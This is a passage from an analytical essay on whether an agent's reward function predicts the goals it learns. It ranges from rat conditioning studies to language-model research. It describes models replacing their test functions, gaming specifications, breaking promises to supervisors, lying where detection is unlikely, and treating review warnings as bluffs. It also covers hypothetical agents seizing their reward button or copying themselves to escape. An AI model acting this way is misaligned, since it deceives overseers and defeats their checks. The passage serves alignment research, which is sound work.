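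Adams then varied the amount of training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets pressed the lever less after they came to dislike the food, but rats that had earned about 500 kept pressing. Both groups had trained under the same reward rule. Someone who knew the rule would expect the rats to press the lever during training, but would also need to know how much they had trained to predict whether they would keep pressing after they came to dislike the food.

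Individual differences may also matter. Several studies found that sign-trackers respond less than goal-trackers to food losing its value, although *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that more recent work disputes this.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) showed rats a lever and then squirted extremely salty water into their mouths. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which the rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted any salt in the new state.

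Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the lever would still have had a strongly negative value, because the rule changes a cue's value only on trials where the outcome follows the cue or fails to. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes similar behavior in earlier experiments with tastes. Rats that had once drunk a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt later sought out the sour or bitter taste by itself when they lacked sodium.

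The brain's reward signals change too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution normally lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons. After sodium depletion, the same solution raised it more than sugar had.

This result is probably the best evidence from animals that knowing a reward function helps to predict behavior in new situations. Someone who knew only which rewards the rats had received would have expected them to avoid the lever, but knowing that salt is rewarding to a rat that lacks sodium would have made the reversal predictable. However, the result supports the value of knowing the reward function in detail more than the value of a simple one, because the simpler rule, "salt is bad," gives the wrong prediction.

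The reversal may also be unusual. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to its authors that can be either punishing or rewarding, depending on the body's state. Smaller changes are common, such as food becoming more rewarding to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. The rats might have been planning toward a remembered reward. Alternatively, the attraction of a cue might depend directly on the body's current state, an explanation that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces to the psychologist Frederick Toates.

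### From innate rewards to human values

Some shard theorists see people as evidence that crude rewards can produce rich values in a fairly regular way. The overview *Shard Theory* illustrates this with a baby and a lollipop. The baby's innate reward circuits can detect sugar on the tongue but contain no concept of a lollipop. When the baby happens to get one into its mouth, these circuits strengthen whatever computations were active just beforehand, including one that responds to a bright red disk. As the baby encounters lollipops in more settings, more such computations get stronger and link together, and eventually the child wants lollipops and can plan to get them.

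The overview also explains why most people avoid heroin even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits. Like Turner's robot that leaves its button alone, they foresee what the reward would do to everything else they care about. A forecaster who equated people's goals with their innate reward would wrongly predict that most people would seek out heroin.

But if the argument is right, each reward produces many values. According to the overview, every feature that the learner can represent and that helps bring about further reward gains some influence. Those features vary with the child's surroundings, so two children with identical taste buds, one raised among lollipops and the other among figs, would come to want different things.

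One objection is that many human desires don't fit this picture well. Parents often want their children to flourish after they themselves die, and they arrange their affairs accordingly, although they can't receive any reward then. A shard theorist could answer that thinking about their children has often led to reward, and that the desire generalizes from those experiences. That may be true, but one could explain almost any desire this way after the fact, so the explanation has little predictive value. The overview acknowledges that it can't explain why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long after making them, and says that the theory will "probably" not pan out.

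Another objection is that the brain's reward function may not be simple. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a much smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that evolution has largely fixed. The smaller part, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, supplies the rewards. By his account, these include food and pain, as well as curiosity and the drives behind love, guilt, fairness and status. He suggests that squirrels bury nuts and people seek status partly because their similar learning systems get different rewards, though he calls this picture oversimplified.

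An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's work describes evidence that some of these rewards take a lot of computation. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practices it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorized song than expected, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a mate instead of practicing alone, the same circuits suppress the error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which signal to different parts of the brain region where the flies learn associations.

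Byrnes and the shard theorists agree that innate circuits can't directly recognize concepts such as debt or popularity. Byrnes has proposed that parts of the learning system connect such concepts to innate reactions by learning to predict those reactions. A person could then feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague even if the innate circuits can't recognize a colleague. The *Asterisk* essay acknowledges that the details of this theory are far from validated.

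So the brain's reward function may be very long even if its many parts are crude. In that case, whatever regularity human values have comes from a complicated reward, and it can't show that simple rewards make values predictable. Byrnes does offer some evidence that the reward matters. He thinks high-functioning sociopaths lack some of the usual social instincts, although they understand the world well and can be highly competent. If he is right, a different innate reward leads to different values in people who are otherwise able to learn the same things. But sociopaths may also differ from other people in ways besides their innate reward, and those differences could help explain their values.

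The regularity could also have other causes. Nearly all children share much of their innate behavior, and they grow up with language and with caregivers and other people who already have human values. Researchers can't change a child's reward while keeping everything else fixed, so they can't measure how much the reward contributes.

### Differences between brains and trained networks

The animal experiments are in one respect too harsh a test of the simplicity claim. An experimenter knows only when the animal gets food, whereas the designer of an artificial agent can read its reward function exactly. Rubbing coins, for example, may itself be rewarding to a raccoon. If so, the raccoon was pursuing its actual reward, and the trainers had misidentified it.

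The salt experiments, by contrast, make the reward function look more useful than it often is for artificial agents. A rat always has its reward circuits and keeps learning from them, so a rule about sodium that had never mattered before could take effect when the rat's body changed. But if a reward rule never mattered while a network was being trained with a policy gradient, it has no effect later, as with the diamonds under water.

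Rats associate illness with tastes, and shock with lights and noises. The reward used to train a network is just a number, so a policy-gradient update would treat a penalty of 1 for illness the same as a penalty of 1 for shock. Any tendency to link certain penalties with certain features would have to come from the network and the training situations.

A network that starts with random weights has no instincts to drift toward. Further training would tend to make an artificial pig toss its coins around less, but only if the delay reduced its reward. With no time limit, no discounting and no penalty per step, an agent that eventually deposited every coin would earn the same reward however long it played with them.

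Researchers can also separate causes in networks that they can't separate in animals. No one can raise the same rat twice, so when two rats respond differently to the same lever, the difference could come from their genes, their early lives or chance. Developers can rule out these explanations by training exact copies of one network.

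## Agents that plan with a learned value function

The rats that went looking for salt may have been planning toward a remembered reward. Some artificial agents certainly plan, because their designers build planning in. These agents use a model of the world to predict the outcomes of several possible plans, score those outcomes with a value function, and carry out the plan with the highest score. Researchers call this model-based reinforcement learning. An agent that uses only a policy goes straight from an observation to an action.

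Suppose a designer connects the reward to a red button on a wall, so that each press gives the agent a reward of 1. Each time the agent sees someone press the button and then gets the reward $r$, the training program updates $V$, the learned value of "button pressed":

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, the first press raises $V$ to 0.5, the second to 0.75 and the third to 0.875. This update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule for a single signal.

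Now somebody promises to press the button if the agent cleans the kitchen. The agent predicts a press with probability 0.9 if it cleans and 0.05 if it sorts books. The two plans score 0.9 × 0.875 ≈ 0.79 and 0.05 × 0.875 ≈ 0.04, so the agent cleans the kitchen, although it has never been rewarded for cleaning. A policy-gradient agent would first have to clean the kitchen by chance, and would then need many rewarded repetitions to learn to do it.

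### The reward button

Steven Byrnes's *Reward button alignment* (2025) uses this mechanism to make probably the best case for the strong reading. A button press is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward, so credit assignment can easily attach value to it. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug, which people want again after a few doses. AlphaZero needs millions of rewards to get good at Go, but he considers this a limitation of AlphaZero rather than of reinforcement learning. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can plan a return visit, including the booking and the bus route.

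Byrnes calls using the button "a terrible plan" because a capable enough agent would try to seize it. He claims only that a designer can deliberately make an agent that wants button presses.

Even this depends on several conditions. The agent has to see the press, perhaps through a video feed. It also has to experience a few presses, just as people have to take a drug to become addicted to it. Any other source of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, has to be much weaker than the button or switched off. The agent should already understand the world fairly well before the first press. To get useful work out of the agent, the designer also needs a record of pressing the button when they promised to.

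Only the condition about other sources of reward concerns how many terms the reward function has. The condition about seeing the press concerns its salience, and the other conditions concern what the agent has experienced and learned.

Byrnes's argument hardly depends on the length of the reward rule. The code may be a single line that gives reward when a button is pressed, but a person decides when to press it, and that decision can be as complicated as the person likes. In one of his examples, the agent starts with $100,000, and the person promises to press the button after withdrawing $1 billion and spending a year checking for "funny business", which they define at their own discretion. Nobody could write this rule as a short program. Byrnes predicts that the agent will want the button pressed, and he would predict the same if the person pressed it for clean dishes. His argument supports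 predicting goals from conspicuous events just before the reward, whether or not the rule behind them is simple.

### Hiding the button

Byrnes also describes a version in which the agent never sees the button. After the agent sends an email, the overseers pause the agent before it can observe anything else. They read the email, choose a score, and restart the agent with that score as its reward. To the agent, the reward seems to come directly from sending the email. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would then feel satisfying to the agent in itself, as swallowing food does to a hungry person.

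If the overseers would score each email the same way in both versions, the two agents have the same reward function. Byrnes still expects one to want button presses and the other to want to send good emails, and a forecaster who knew only the reward function couldn't tell which was which. The agents in this thought experiment are more capable than today's, but the argument relies on ordinary credit assignment, which can only give credit to things the agent represents.

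However, hiding the button doesn't make the plan safe, and Byrnes's example of lying helps explain why. Penalizing lies amounts to penalizing getting caught, so a planner may look for ways to lie without being caught.

Suppose the overseers catch 80% of an agent's lies and give a penalty of 1 for each lie they catch. The value function learns a value of −1 for "has been caught", 0 for "got away with it", and −0.8, the average, for "has told a lie". A planner that looks only one step ahead scores every lie at −0.8. A planner that uses the same values but looks further ahead may see that a particular lie has only a 1% chance of being caught. It scores that lie at −0.01 and will tell it for any benefit worth more than 0.01.

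If the penalties are given out of the agent's sight, it can't observe getting caught, but it can still learn which kinds of lies bring a penalty. In the discussion under *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes predicts that agents trained this way will learn some notion of sneakiness and will value seeming to complete a task instead of completing it. He expects even the agent with the hidden button to try to copy itself onto the internet, where the copy could gain power.

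### After the agent gains power

A forecaster who expects the agent to want button presses still can't tell much about what it will do to get them. Suppose honest work would earn ten presses, while trying to seize the button would earn 1,000 if it succeeds and none if it fails. An agent that maximizes the expected number of presses will work as long as it thinks the attempt has less than a 1% chance of success. Above 1%, it will try to seize the button, although the value it places on a press hasn't changed. So the forecaster also needs to know what the agent can do and what it believes it can do. Byrnes sets this problem aside at first by assuming that security is good enough to rule out such plans.

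He finds it hard to say what the agent would do if it gained power. It might force people to press the button, drug them so that they want to, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. In training, a person always pressed one particular button willingly, so the rewards don't distinguish between these options. The agent would choose by applying its value function to situations unlike any it had experienced.

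One commenter doubted that the agent would keep wanting button presses even before that point. People addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it, or to find a better drug. An AI might likewise remove its desire for the button, or pursue the internal state that a press produces. Byrnes replied that people want to quit because they have other drives, which the designer of this agent would have switched off. If the agent tried pressing other red buttons, it would get no reward and soon lose interest in them.

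Another commenter asked whether the agent would also come to value events that lead up to a press, such as a person walking toward the button. Temporal-difference learning, the usual way to train a value function, does have this effect, because it moves the value of each situation toward the reward plus the value of the next situation. Suppose someone walks to the button before each of the three presses in the earlier example. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting, the value of seeing the person walk over is 0 after the first press, 0.25 after the second and 0.5 after the third. If the person then walks over and doesn't press, the value falls back to 0.25.

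As Byrnes argues, further experience can correct some mistaken values, but he recognizes two exceptions. An agent may do something irreversible, such as changing its own code, before experience can correct the value that led to it. It may also avoid something so consistently that it never finds out what the reward would have been, like a person who never tries an addictive drug. These exceptions are a serious problem for forecasting because they include many of the actions that designers most need to predict.

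### Silver and Sutton's proposal

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic about directing such agents. They expect future agents to surpass people by learning mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable quantities such as profit, exam results or energy use. Byrnes quotes their proposal at length in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

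Silver and Sutton suggest that one simple reward signal might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because achieving "a simple goal in a complex environment" can require many skills. Their claim is about what simple rewards can teach an agent to do, and it could be true even if nobody could predict the agent's goals.

Silver and Sutton accept that a single signal wouldn't by itself produce an agent that does whatever its user asks, so they propose a neural network that chooses and combines signals to suit each request. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. The reward function would be long and changeable, but they think it could steer the agent reliably.

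Byrnes objects that an agent could increase the step count by forcing the user to exercise endlessly. It could also attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, which at two shakes per second would record 172,800 steps a day. User feedback could change how much each signal counts, but Byrnes, who calls a set of 100 adjustable signals a "100-dimensional snake pit", argues that this doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

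Byrnes agrees that developers can deal with such failures for now by watching what an agent does, turning it off and changing the reward. He expects this to stop working once agents can foresee the correction and plan around it. A crucial question is whether every combination of signals is dangerous, and he supports his answer with examples rather than a proof.

Byrnes confidently predicts that these agents would, by default, be indifferent to people and cooperate only while it benefited them. He makes this prediction for the whole range of rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, whether they use one signal or a hundred. Like Krakovna and Kramar's result about avoiding shutdown, the prediction doesn't get more accurate when the reward gets simpler. Byrnes would expect better agents from a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself, as human social instincts seem to, but he says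 nobody knows how to write one.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now pursuing the approach. It trains agents without pretraining or human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors. Turner's diamond plan relies on the agent having roughly human concepts before the rewards begin, and Byrnes suggests videos as one way for the button agent to learn about the world. An agent that learned its concepts without human data might notice different things, which would make it harder to predict what it would associate with reward and therefore what goals it would learn.

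### Taking control of the reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced planner may conclude that its goal is the reward signal itself. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

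The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The two numbers have always been equal, so all of its experience fits both explanations. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. When it does, the reward matches the paper. From then on, the best way to get reward is to control what the camera sees and stop anyone from interfering.

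The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out with a very strong bias toward the explanation involving the box.
4. Tests are cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would let it take control of its reward.
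6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, such as people trying to stop it.

The third assumption involves a kind of simplicity. Suppose the camera explanation takes ten more bits to describe than the box explanation, and the agent halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so it gives the camera explanation a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the box usually shows 0.6, that the agent loses one day's reward by testing, and that controlling the camera would raise the reward to 1. The expected benefit of the test is about 0.0004 for each remaining day, so the test is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than roughly 1,500 days. With 100 extra bits, the test would not be worthwhile over any realistic amount of time.

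Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess. The explanation "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one involving the Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. But an agent that does useful work in the world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so an explanation that involves them adds little complexity. So the same short reward rule can lead to a predictable goal in one environment and an ambiguous one in another.

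Designers can't easily remove the ambiguity with more training. They could cover the camera a few times and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count," but the agent could then conclude that the reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone is pressing that button. Cohen thinks it might be possible to make the camera explanation so complicated that the agent ignores it, but offers this only as something to investigate. Agents that care only about the next few rewards would have little reason to run the test, and Cohen and colleagues discuss such agents as one possible solution.

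In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen estimated how likely the assumptions are to hold for dangerously advanced agents built by people who take no precautions against this problem. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he gave only a 10% chance that every such agent would violate at least one assumption. These estimates are personal judgments and cover only agents that plan over the long term.

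The argument is most convincing for an agent that chooses plans by predicting reward. Byrnes's planner instead scores outcomes with a learned value function, which can disagree with the reward function. For example, some people avoid heroin even though it would be rewarding. Byrnes points out in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some people with addictions even take medicines such as naltrexone, in effect changing their own reward function. Similarly, a planner might correctly predict that covering the camera would bring more reward and still give that plan a low score.

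Cohen doesn't accept people as a guide to trained agents, because people also have instincts that they didn't learn from reward. This is a fair point about people, but it doesn't show that future planners will predict reward directly. A forecaster would need to know both the reward function and the kind of planner the designer had built.

### Whether planners escape Turner's argument

Turner's claim that trained agents won't mainly seek reward doesn't cover agents built to plan for it, since he limited his essay to model-free methods. Byrnes sees no conflict between their views. In the comments on *Reward button alignment*, he says Turner was denying that every agent must end up wanting the button pressed, while Byrnes himself argues that a designer can produce an agent that does. He also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward, comparing the agent to a hungry person,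 who wants to eat rather than to receive a reward signal.

Cohen disagrees with Turner more directly. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he imagines an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what raises the score and do that, so he argues that it must be pursuing reward deliberately. This seems right for such an agent, and the recurrent network that learned to switch levers did something similar on a small scale. Cohen adds that the agent would try this strategy elsewhere and find that it works. This is less certain, because in a familiar task the strategy may earn no more reward than simply doing the task.

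People most often cite AlphaZero as a counterexample to Turner's view. AlphaZero searches through possible future moves and scores most positions with a value network, but if the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result. Turner argued that AlphaZero isn't a counterexample, because most of its search uses learned estimates, so the system might pursue something that correlated with winning in training, such as capturing pieces. A critic replied that AlphaZero does optimize reward, because with enough search, actual results replace the network's estimates.

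Whether AlphaZero chooses a given move based on the game's reward or on the value network's estimate depends on how far its search gets. Suppose the value network gives a low score to any position in which AlphaZero has lost its queen, but sacrificing the queen would force checkmate. If the checkmate is three moves away and the search reaches it, the search finds a reward of 1 and AlphaZero makes the sacrifice. If the checkmate is 30 moves away, the search may stop before reaching it, in which case AlphaZero keeps its queen.

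When the search can rely on actual results, the reward function is very useful for predicting the agent's behavior. When they are ahead, Go programs that search this way give up points to make a win more certain. Someone who knew that the reward depended only on winning, not on the margin, could have predicted this.

But the forecast works because the program can check its plans against the reward function, and it can do this even when the function is complicated. If the rules also gave 0.001 for each point of the winning margin, or had a thousand exceptions, the search would apply them just as exactly. A forecaster would have more to calculate but would know the program's goal just as well. Even the clause penalizing diamonds under water, which had no effect on the policy-gradient agent, would affect a planner that ran the reward code on predicted outcomes.

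Outside games and simulations, designers rarely have code that can score an imagined future, so agents that plan have to use a learned value function. If a clause of the reward function never applied during training, it may have no effect on the learned value function.

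## Language models trained with reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text and only later apply reinforcement learning. The text includes programming manuals, exam advice and papers about AI systems that exploit their rewards. The model has therefore learned the concepts of a reward, a task, a test and a grader (the automated process that scores its answers) before it receives any reward. Any of these concepts can help to produce a rewarded answer, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any of them.

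The reward is often very simple. A model learning to program might get 1 if its code passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't. A model can get this reward by trying to solve the user's problem, to make the tests pass, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Models with these three goals act alike unless a test is wrong, the model can change the tests, or the grader rewards something the user doesn't want.

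### A test the model could replace

*Steering RL Training* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The training program checked each answer by calling a function named run_tests(). A loophole let the model replace this function by writing its own run_tests() in its answer. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole.

Before training, the model exploited the loophole, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. In every run, the model found it within about 100 training steps, and the trained models then cheated on 79% of test problems, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. On another 14%, they solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Some of the replacement functions checked nothing, and others checked only a few cases whose answers the model had written into its code.

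At the starting rate of 0.09%, 256 answers per training step yield about one attempt to cheat every four steps. This starting rate is 900 times the one in the earlier example, where an agent needed about 25 million updates to adopt a reward-focused strategy. Cheating also earned much more reward than honest work on problems that the model couldn't solve.

Models trained on the same problems without the loophole almost never cheated, so a single bug in a very short reward caused the cheating. Making the reward longer, by adding a penalty for every answer that a perfectly accurate monitor flagged as a hack, also reduced cheating to about zero. Removing the flagged answers from training instead left a cheating rate of 0.9%, because the model could still earn reward for answers that were correct but also replaced the tests.

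Reinforcement learning can also increase cheating on tasks outside the training set. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning. It tests them in eight settings for specification gaming, which means scoring well in a way that designers or users didn't intend. In one setting, a customer service agent has to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and a model that games the task tends to leave out the link when the customer is angry.

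In every pair, the model with more training gamed more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. The larger increase on coding tasks makes sense for models that had practiced on math and programming problems. Some of the increase may only reflect skill, though, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

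### Opposite beliefs about the grader

It is harder to tell whether a model aims to please its grader, because pleasing the grader and helping the user usually lead to the same code. The model's written reasoning can provide clues, but it may leave out beliefs that affect what the model does. If researchers state the grader's preferences in the prompt, the model may infer that it is being tested.

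*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what models believed. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader favors.

Their simplest tests used harmless matters of coding style. For example, a programmer can build a list in Python with a for-loop or with a more compact form called a comprehension. The researchers had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, in which OpenAI's grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They trained one copy of a model to predict these documents, and another copy to predict documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then solved ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

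$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

where $R$ is the share of answers with comprehensions. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means that the model sides with users.

The documents described only what each party wanted, because a model given descriptions of AIs obeying graders might imitate them. They also had to include another party whose preference conflicted with the grader's. In early trials that described only one party's preference, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents saying that European law favored comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law and began to write comprehensions.

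Højmark and colleagues then used the same method to test honesty. They used checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3 that included no safety training. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool during a coding task that it could complete only with that tool.

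| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when grader favored completion | Broke the promise when grader favored honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader favored completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the early checkpoint would break its promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late one. Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table. Learning that the grader favored completion therefore changed little, but learning that it favored honesty made the model keep its promise, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished. The belief about the grader also affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one in a second test, where the model had a reason to falsify regulatory reports.

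The coding-style tests support the same conclusion. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints had merely become better at learning from documents. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short Python problems, but results were mixed on some longer tasks.

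Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to hack coding tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted toward the grader by an average of 33 points, and the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, training to hack raised the average shift only from 2 points to 15. Because the documents never mentioned the particular hacks, the researchers infer that the models had learned a broad tendency to satisfy the grader.

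In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the same two base models to hack a wide range of coding tasks and reached a more modest conclusion. Their models cheated readily when it was obvious how to score, but seldom explored new environments for weaknesses. In a maze task, for instance, a model could have found the file containing the reward function. It usually didn't look, but it exploited the file the few times it found it. Yudelson and Ivanov think training taught the models a set of tricks and only a slight drive to use them. The two results are compatible, because a model may do what it believes a grader wants without making much effort to find out what that is.

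Højmark and colleagues had to revise the documents repeatedly before the method worked, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean that the documents had failed. They tested the method on models trained to please one known party, and it usually identified that party. But the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the checkpoints were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

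The released o3 may well seek reward less than the late checkpoint does. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the instructions call for one kind of number while stray text hints that the other kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It also followed hints labeled "score" or "grade", but not hints labeled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply obeying any conspicuous text. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that the warning was a bluff and took the reward anyway.

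These results bear on the strong reading. If a model does whatever it thinks the grader rewards, then knowing the grader helps a forecaster a great deal. It helps just as much with thirty rules as with one, provided the model knows them. But the two copies of the late checkpoint had gone through exactly the same reinforcement learning. A forecaster who knew only the reward function from that training would have made the same prediction for both, and would have been badly wrong about one of them.

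### Whether these models optimize reward

Turner says that cheating language models don't refute his prediction that training won't produce agents that value reward above everything else, because "reward hacking" refers to two different behaviors. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected test results into its program. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. Turner thinks almost all the reward hacking that researchers have observed is specification gaming.

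Anthropic has studied whether specification gaming can develop into tampering with the reward. By Turner's count, its model Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although Anthropic designed the experiment to lead it there gradually. This supports his view that specification gaming doesn't easily develop into tampering. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if tampering earned reward many times during training. At first, Qwen3-4B also tried to replace its tests in fewer than one in a thousand answers.

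Turner nevertheless considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that language models have already learned about reward before this training begins. Their training data also includes many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and the models may imitate those AIs. Finally, he now finds it easier than he expected to give models a chosen goal, which could be reward.

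He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer by accident, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a trained model that meets three conditions:

1. Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it chooses reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
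2. The behavior comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that tell the model to maximize reward.
3. The model tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The new results don't meet these conditions. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, but doing so also completed the task, so the model gave up honesty without giving up the task. Neither choice of coding style sacrificed the task. The number test comes closer to the first condition because the model disobeyed the request in order to get the reward, but it is one tiny task and the model didn't tamper with the grader.

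Qwen3-4B is probably the hardest case for Turner's distinction, because it replaced the function that determined its reward, which could be called tampering. But all its tasks were LeetCode problems, and it may have been unable to solve many of them, in which case it never had to choose between solving a problem and getting the reward. When the tests are the reward function, gaming a specification is hard to distinguish from tampering with a reward.

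Turner also warns against taking a model's words literally. "To get higher reward, I should do this" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", or an imitation of how AIs talk in stories. The model may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues don't rely only on such statements, because they show that behavior changes with the belief, but they can't show whether the model wants reward for itself or as a means. A comment under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* suggests that asking the model wouldn't settle this, because the late checkpoint responds to almost any question by reasoning at length about what the questioner wants to hear.

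### The same reward under different instructions

Developers can change what a model learns by changing the training prompt without changing the reward. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training to do something they don't want it to do, such as cheating on tests, and remove this instruction after training.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time, and training rewards cheating until the rate reaches 99%. On the score scale from the earlier examples, these rates correspond to −2.2 and 4.6, so training has to add 6.8. If the prompt "cheat if you can" raises the starting rate to 90%, a score of 2.2, training has to add only 2.4. Suppose half of this increase strengthens a general habit of cheating and half strengthens a habit tied to the prompt. When the prompt is removed after training, the model's score is −1.0 and it cheats 27%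 of the time, compared with 99% if it had been trained without the prompt. This resembles blocking in animals, because the prompt already accounts for most of the behavior.

The example implies that a prompt should protect better if it draws out the bad behavior more strongly before training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found this relationship in four settings, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, three prompts made a model very sycophantic but protected it poorly.

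Small differences in wording can also matter. In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure computer code and found that prompts mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented the models from becoming malicious in general, while prompts mentioning being "evil" worked less well. Even an inoculated model could misbehave again when the researchers later told it "You write secure code". *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain this. It reports that a prompt brings back the behavior more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, and that this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording does.

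Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples and receives no reward. In the reinforcement learning runs with Qwen3-4B, inoculation gave only modest protection, which varied from run to run, and it also somewhat reduced programming ability. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models the opposite instruction, never to hack. The rate of hacking fell briefly, then recovered, and the models' behavior on other tests hardly changed. So prompts can change what a model learns from reward, though apparently not all of them do.

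*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes a model that learned to cheat from examples that contained no cheating. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote programs for tasks that each included one incorrect test. Its instructions encouraged it to pass the tests even if it had to treat the incorrect one as a special case, and it did so 28% of the time. The experimenters discarded these answers and trained the model on the honest ones, with the instruction to cheat removed. It then cheated more than before on new tasks of the same kind. When the experimenters kept the instruction during training, the model cheated less.

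This is probably because the model also learned from the reasoning before each honest answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. Among other models trained on the same examples, GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more than it did after training with the original instruction in place.

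Turner, who suggested the idea behind the experiment, thinks it supports his view that training strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded answer. One commenter objected that training needn't strengthen the hidden computations that produced the written reasoning. Training clearly makes that reasoning more likely, because the model learns to reproduce the text, but the network might find an easier way to produce the same words. This objection seems right, and training on the answers without the reasoning would help show how much the reasoning matters. The experiment also used imitation rather than reward, so it shows only that correct labels on the final answers aren't enough to determine what a model learns.

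### Giving the model a character first

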